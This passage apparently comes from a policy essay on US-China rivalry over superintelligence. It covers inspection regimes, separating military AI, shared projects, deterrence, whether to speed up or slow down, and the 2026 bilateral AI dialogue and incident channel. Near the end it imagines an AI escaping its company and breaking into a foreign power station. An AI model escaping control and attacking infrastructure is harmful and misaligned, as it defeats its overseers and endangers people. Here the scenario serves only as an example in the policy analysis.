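In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why arms control works for some technologies and not others. It depends on how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones and how widely a country uses the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely, and if the technology is also widely used, a close examination reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

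Nuclear technology is fairly easy to inspect because only a small part of the economy uses it. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks. An AI inspector, however, might have to see a company's algorithms and training data and how the army uses the company's models, which would reveal the army's weaknesses to an enemy. Vaynman and Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, and they think an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail.

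Katzke and Futerman use the same theory and accept its conclusion for AI in general, but think superintelligence is an exception. They expect a project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. No economy could depend on a system that didn't exist yet. Inspectors would learn few military secrets if the army ran its own AI in other buildings.

They are probably right that such a project would be hard to hide, but it could still be hard to recognise. Companies train their commercial models in the largest data centres, and a model that millions of people use for office work could also help to design superintelligence. Many people therefore already depend on systems that might lead to superintelligence, even though nobody depends on superintelligence itself yet. An inspector who saw a huge training run would still have to decide whether it was for a commercial chatbot or for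 something forbidden, and even the company might not know.

A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting the size of every training run, whatever it was for. Inspectors would then count chips instead of judging intentions. But countries would have to give up the largest civilian models too, which is a much bigger sacrifice than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They admit in a footnote that a project would be harder to detect if developers could split training between distant sites or needed much less computing power. The two countries would also have to keep renegotiating the limit to lower it as algorithms improved.

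If inspectors caught a country cheating, the others would again have to decide whether to attack. Katzke and Futerman hope that fear of such a war would make states comply. Inspections would at least give a government better evidence than it would have without a treaty.

#### Keeping military AI separate

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise rather than trying to limit AI itself. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree to use different hardware, safety features or digital markings for military systems. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts.

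Rockets are one precedent. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. Later they moved the missiles into underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. These differences made the two easy to tell apart, although neither government had intended that.

This might work well for drones and missiles that use AI. It would help less with superintelligence, because the danger might come from a civilian system that its government had not yet put to military use. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no major power will get far ahead of the others. If that is true, rivals have much less to fear in the first place.

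### Sharing the project or its benefits

Countries could build superintelligence together instead of stopping it. If American and Chinese scientists worked in the same laboratory, each government would know how far the project had got, and neither would gain an advantage over the other when it succeeded.

A joint project's computers would have to be in some country, and that country could expel the other members' staff just before the project was finished. The United States ended its nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, only a year after they had built the atomic bomb together. The members could put parts of the system in different countries so that none of them could run it alone, but this would slow the work. A host that had secretly copied the missing parts could also continue without the others.

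In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that even a project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat if it included American allies who could restrain Washington. The allies could restrain Washington only if they had real control over the system. Chinese officials might still doubt that they would, because allied objections did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003.

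The leader could also build superintelligence alone and share the benefits. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only while the other side behaves well. If China received new medicines and cheap energy every year, it would lose them by attacking. But the United States could stop the deliveries at any time, so China would still depend on American goodwill.

Sharing the technology itself would be more reassuring, since a country with its own copy would not have to rely on anyone's promise. But the leader would find this much harder to accept. Mueller warns that sharing technology makes a rival better able to attack, and a stolen or badly guarded copy could end up with someone far more dangerous than the Chinese government.

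### Leaving rivals able to protect themselves

A rival with a secure nuclear deterrent would have less to fear from a broken promise. The United States and the Soviet Union based the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 on this idea. It allowed each country only 200 interceptors across two sites, so that each could be confident that its own missiles would get through. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite. The treaty worked for three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

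A new treaty could limit interceptors and the satellites and underwater drones that might find submarines. It could not easily limit the software that analyses their data, so China might still worry that the Americans had secretly located its launchers. The United States could help by not objecting if China built more submarines or moved its missiles more often. That would be unpopular in Washington, but Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to maintain stability rather than to win a war.

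#### Mutual restraint and resilience

Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, would protect more than nuclear weapons. The United States and China would first formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other, invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for cyberattacks and other disasters. The aim is to make any attacker expect retaliation, as in the Cold War.

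Mazarr accepts that the two sides trust each other too little for the promises to work alone. The promises would also help the leader more than its rival, because the rival is the one with a reason to attack. An American promise not to sabotage the Chinese project would still help China somewhat, since it would improve China's chance of catching up and so might shorten the American advantage.

It is harder to reassure rivals about the investment. If each country spends enough to be sure it won't fall behind, both may end up racing. Mazarr thinks this is manageable because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, but he admits that a single dramatic threshold would change the situation.

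Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy requires even less trust. It relies on resilience and on ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and it draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It does not try to win the race or slow it down.

The advice is meant for the United States, but a Chinese government that followed it might feel less need to strike, because it would expect to survive losing the race. This works if AGI makes the winner only somewhat stronger. If superintelligence gave the winner a decisive advantage, no preparations would be enough, and a government that believed this would not be reassured by them.

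### Is it safer to hurry or to slow down?

Slowing AI down could give governments time to negotiate these remedies, most of which would take years, but Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that delay could make war more likely. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are or what they intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

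AGI might then make such crises easier to manage. Before blockading a port, for example, a president could ask it to simulate how the other side was likely to react. Kreps hopes rivals could run similar simulations and reach similar conclusions about which actions were too dangerous.

Kreps's Cold War comparison doesn't entirely support her argument, because by 1962 both governments knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. They were uncertain about each other's intentions, and a faster arms race would not have made those clearer. Kreps also assumes that governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and the size of data centres. She concedes that a country might lose by being open while its rival kept secrets, and a hurried race would probably make both countries more secretive.

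In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, argues that speed itself is the danger. Companies sometimes held back finished models for many months, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks with a new one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage fears that governments will cut corners in the same way, and that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

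Part of the disagreement is about dates. Kreps wrote in 2025 about full AGI arriving in 15 to 30 years, and it would make sense to shorten a wait that long and tense. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period is nearly over, and hurrying would shorten it only slightly while leaving even less time for diplomacy.

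In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could also show foreign governments what a company was building, but Beijing would have little reason to believe them if they were all Americans working under American secrecy laws.

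In the bargaining model, a slower rise leaves the leader more time to compensate its rival, which is another reason to slow down. However, if only the leader slowed down, it would give up part of its lead, and China would welcome that much more than Congress would.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the common objection that slowing AI down would also slow research on controlling it, because researchers need advanced models to study. They still think cooperation would bring most of the benefits of a race at much lower risk. They add that racing makes sense only if the other side is certain to race, and that a country's own behaviour affects whether its rival races.

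Kreps is right that a slow race can be dangerous if nobody knows what anyone else is doing, so a slowdown would be much safer with inspections. Without them, each side would have more time to negotiate but also to suspect the other of cheating.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about this. In September 2026, officials discussed AI during trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. A few days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the countries had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence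 dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

The closest precedent for the channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States used the hotline to tell the Soviets that the aircraft it was sending were only going to help the crew. Similarly, if an American company's AI escaped and broke into a Chinese power station, Washington could use an AI channel to warn Beijing before anyone mistook the break-in for an act of war.

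By 11 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and planned to advance the talks in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time that year.

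These plans deal with accidents and misunderstandings, which are easier to discuss than the balance of power. They could make an unintended war less likely, and shared testing methods would help inspectors if the two countries ever agreed to inspections. But China can't find out over a hotline what an American president would do with superintelligence, and a government that is hiding a model won't submit it for testing.
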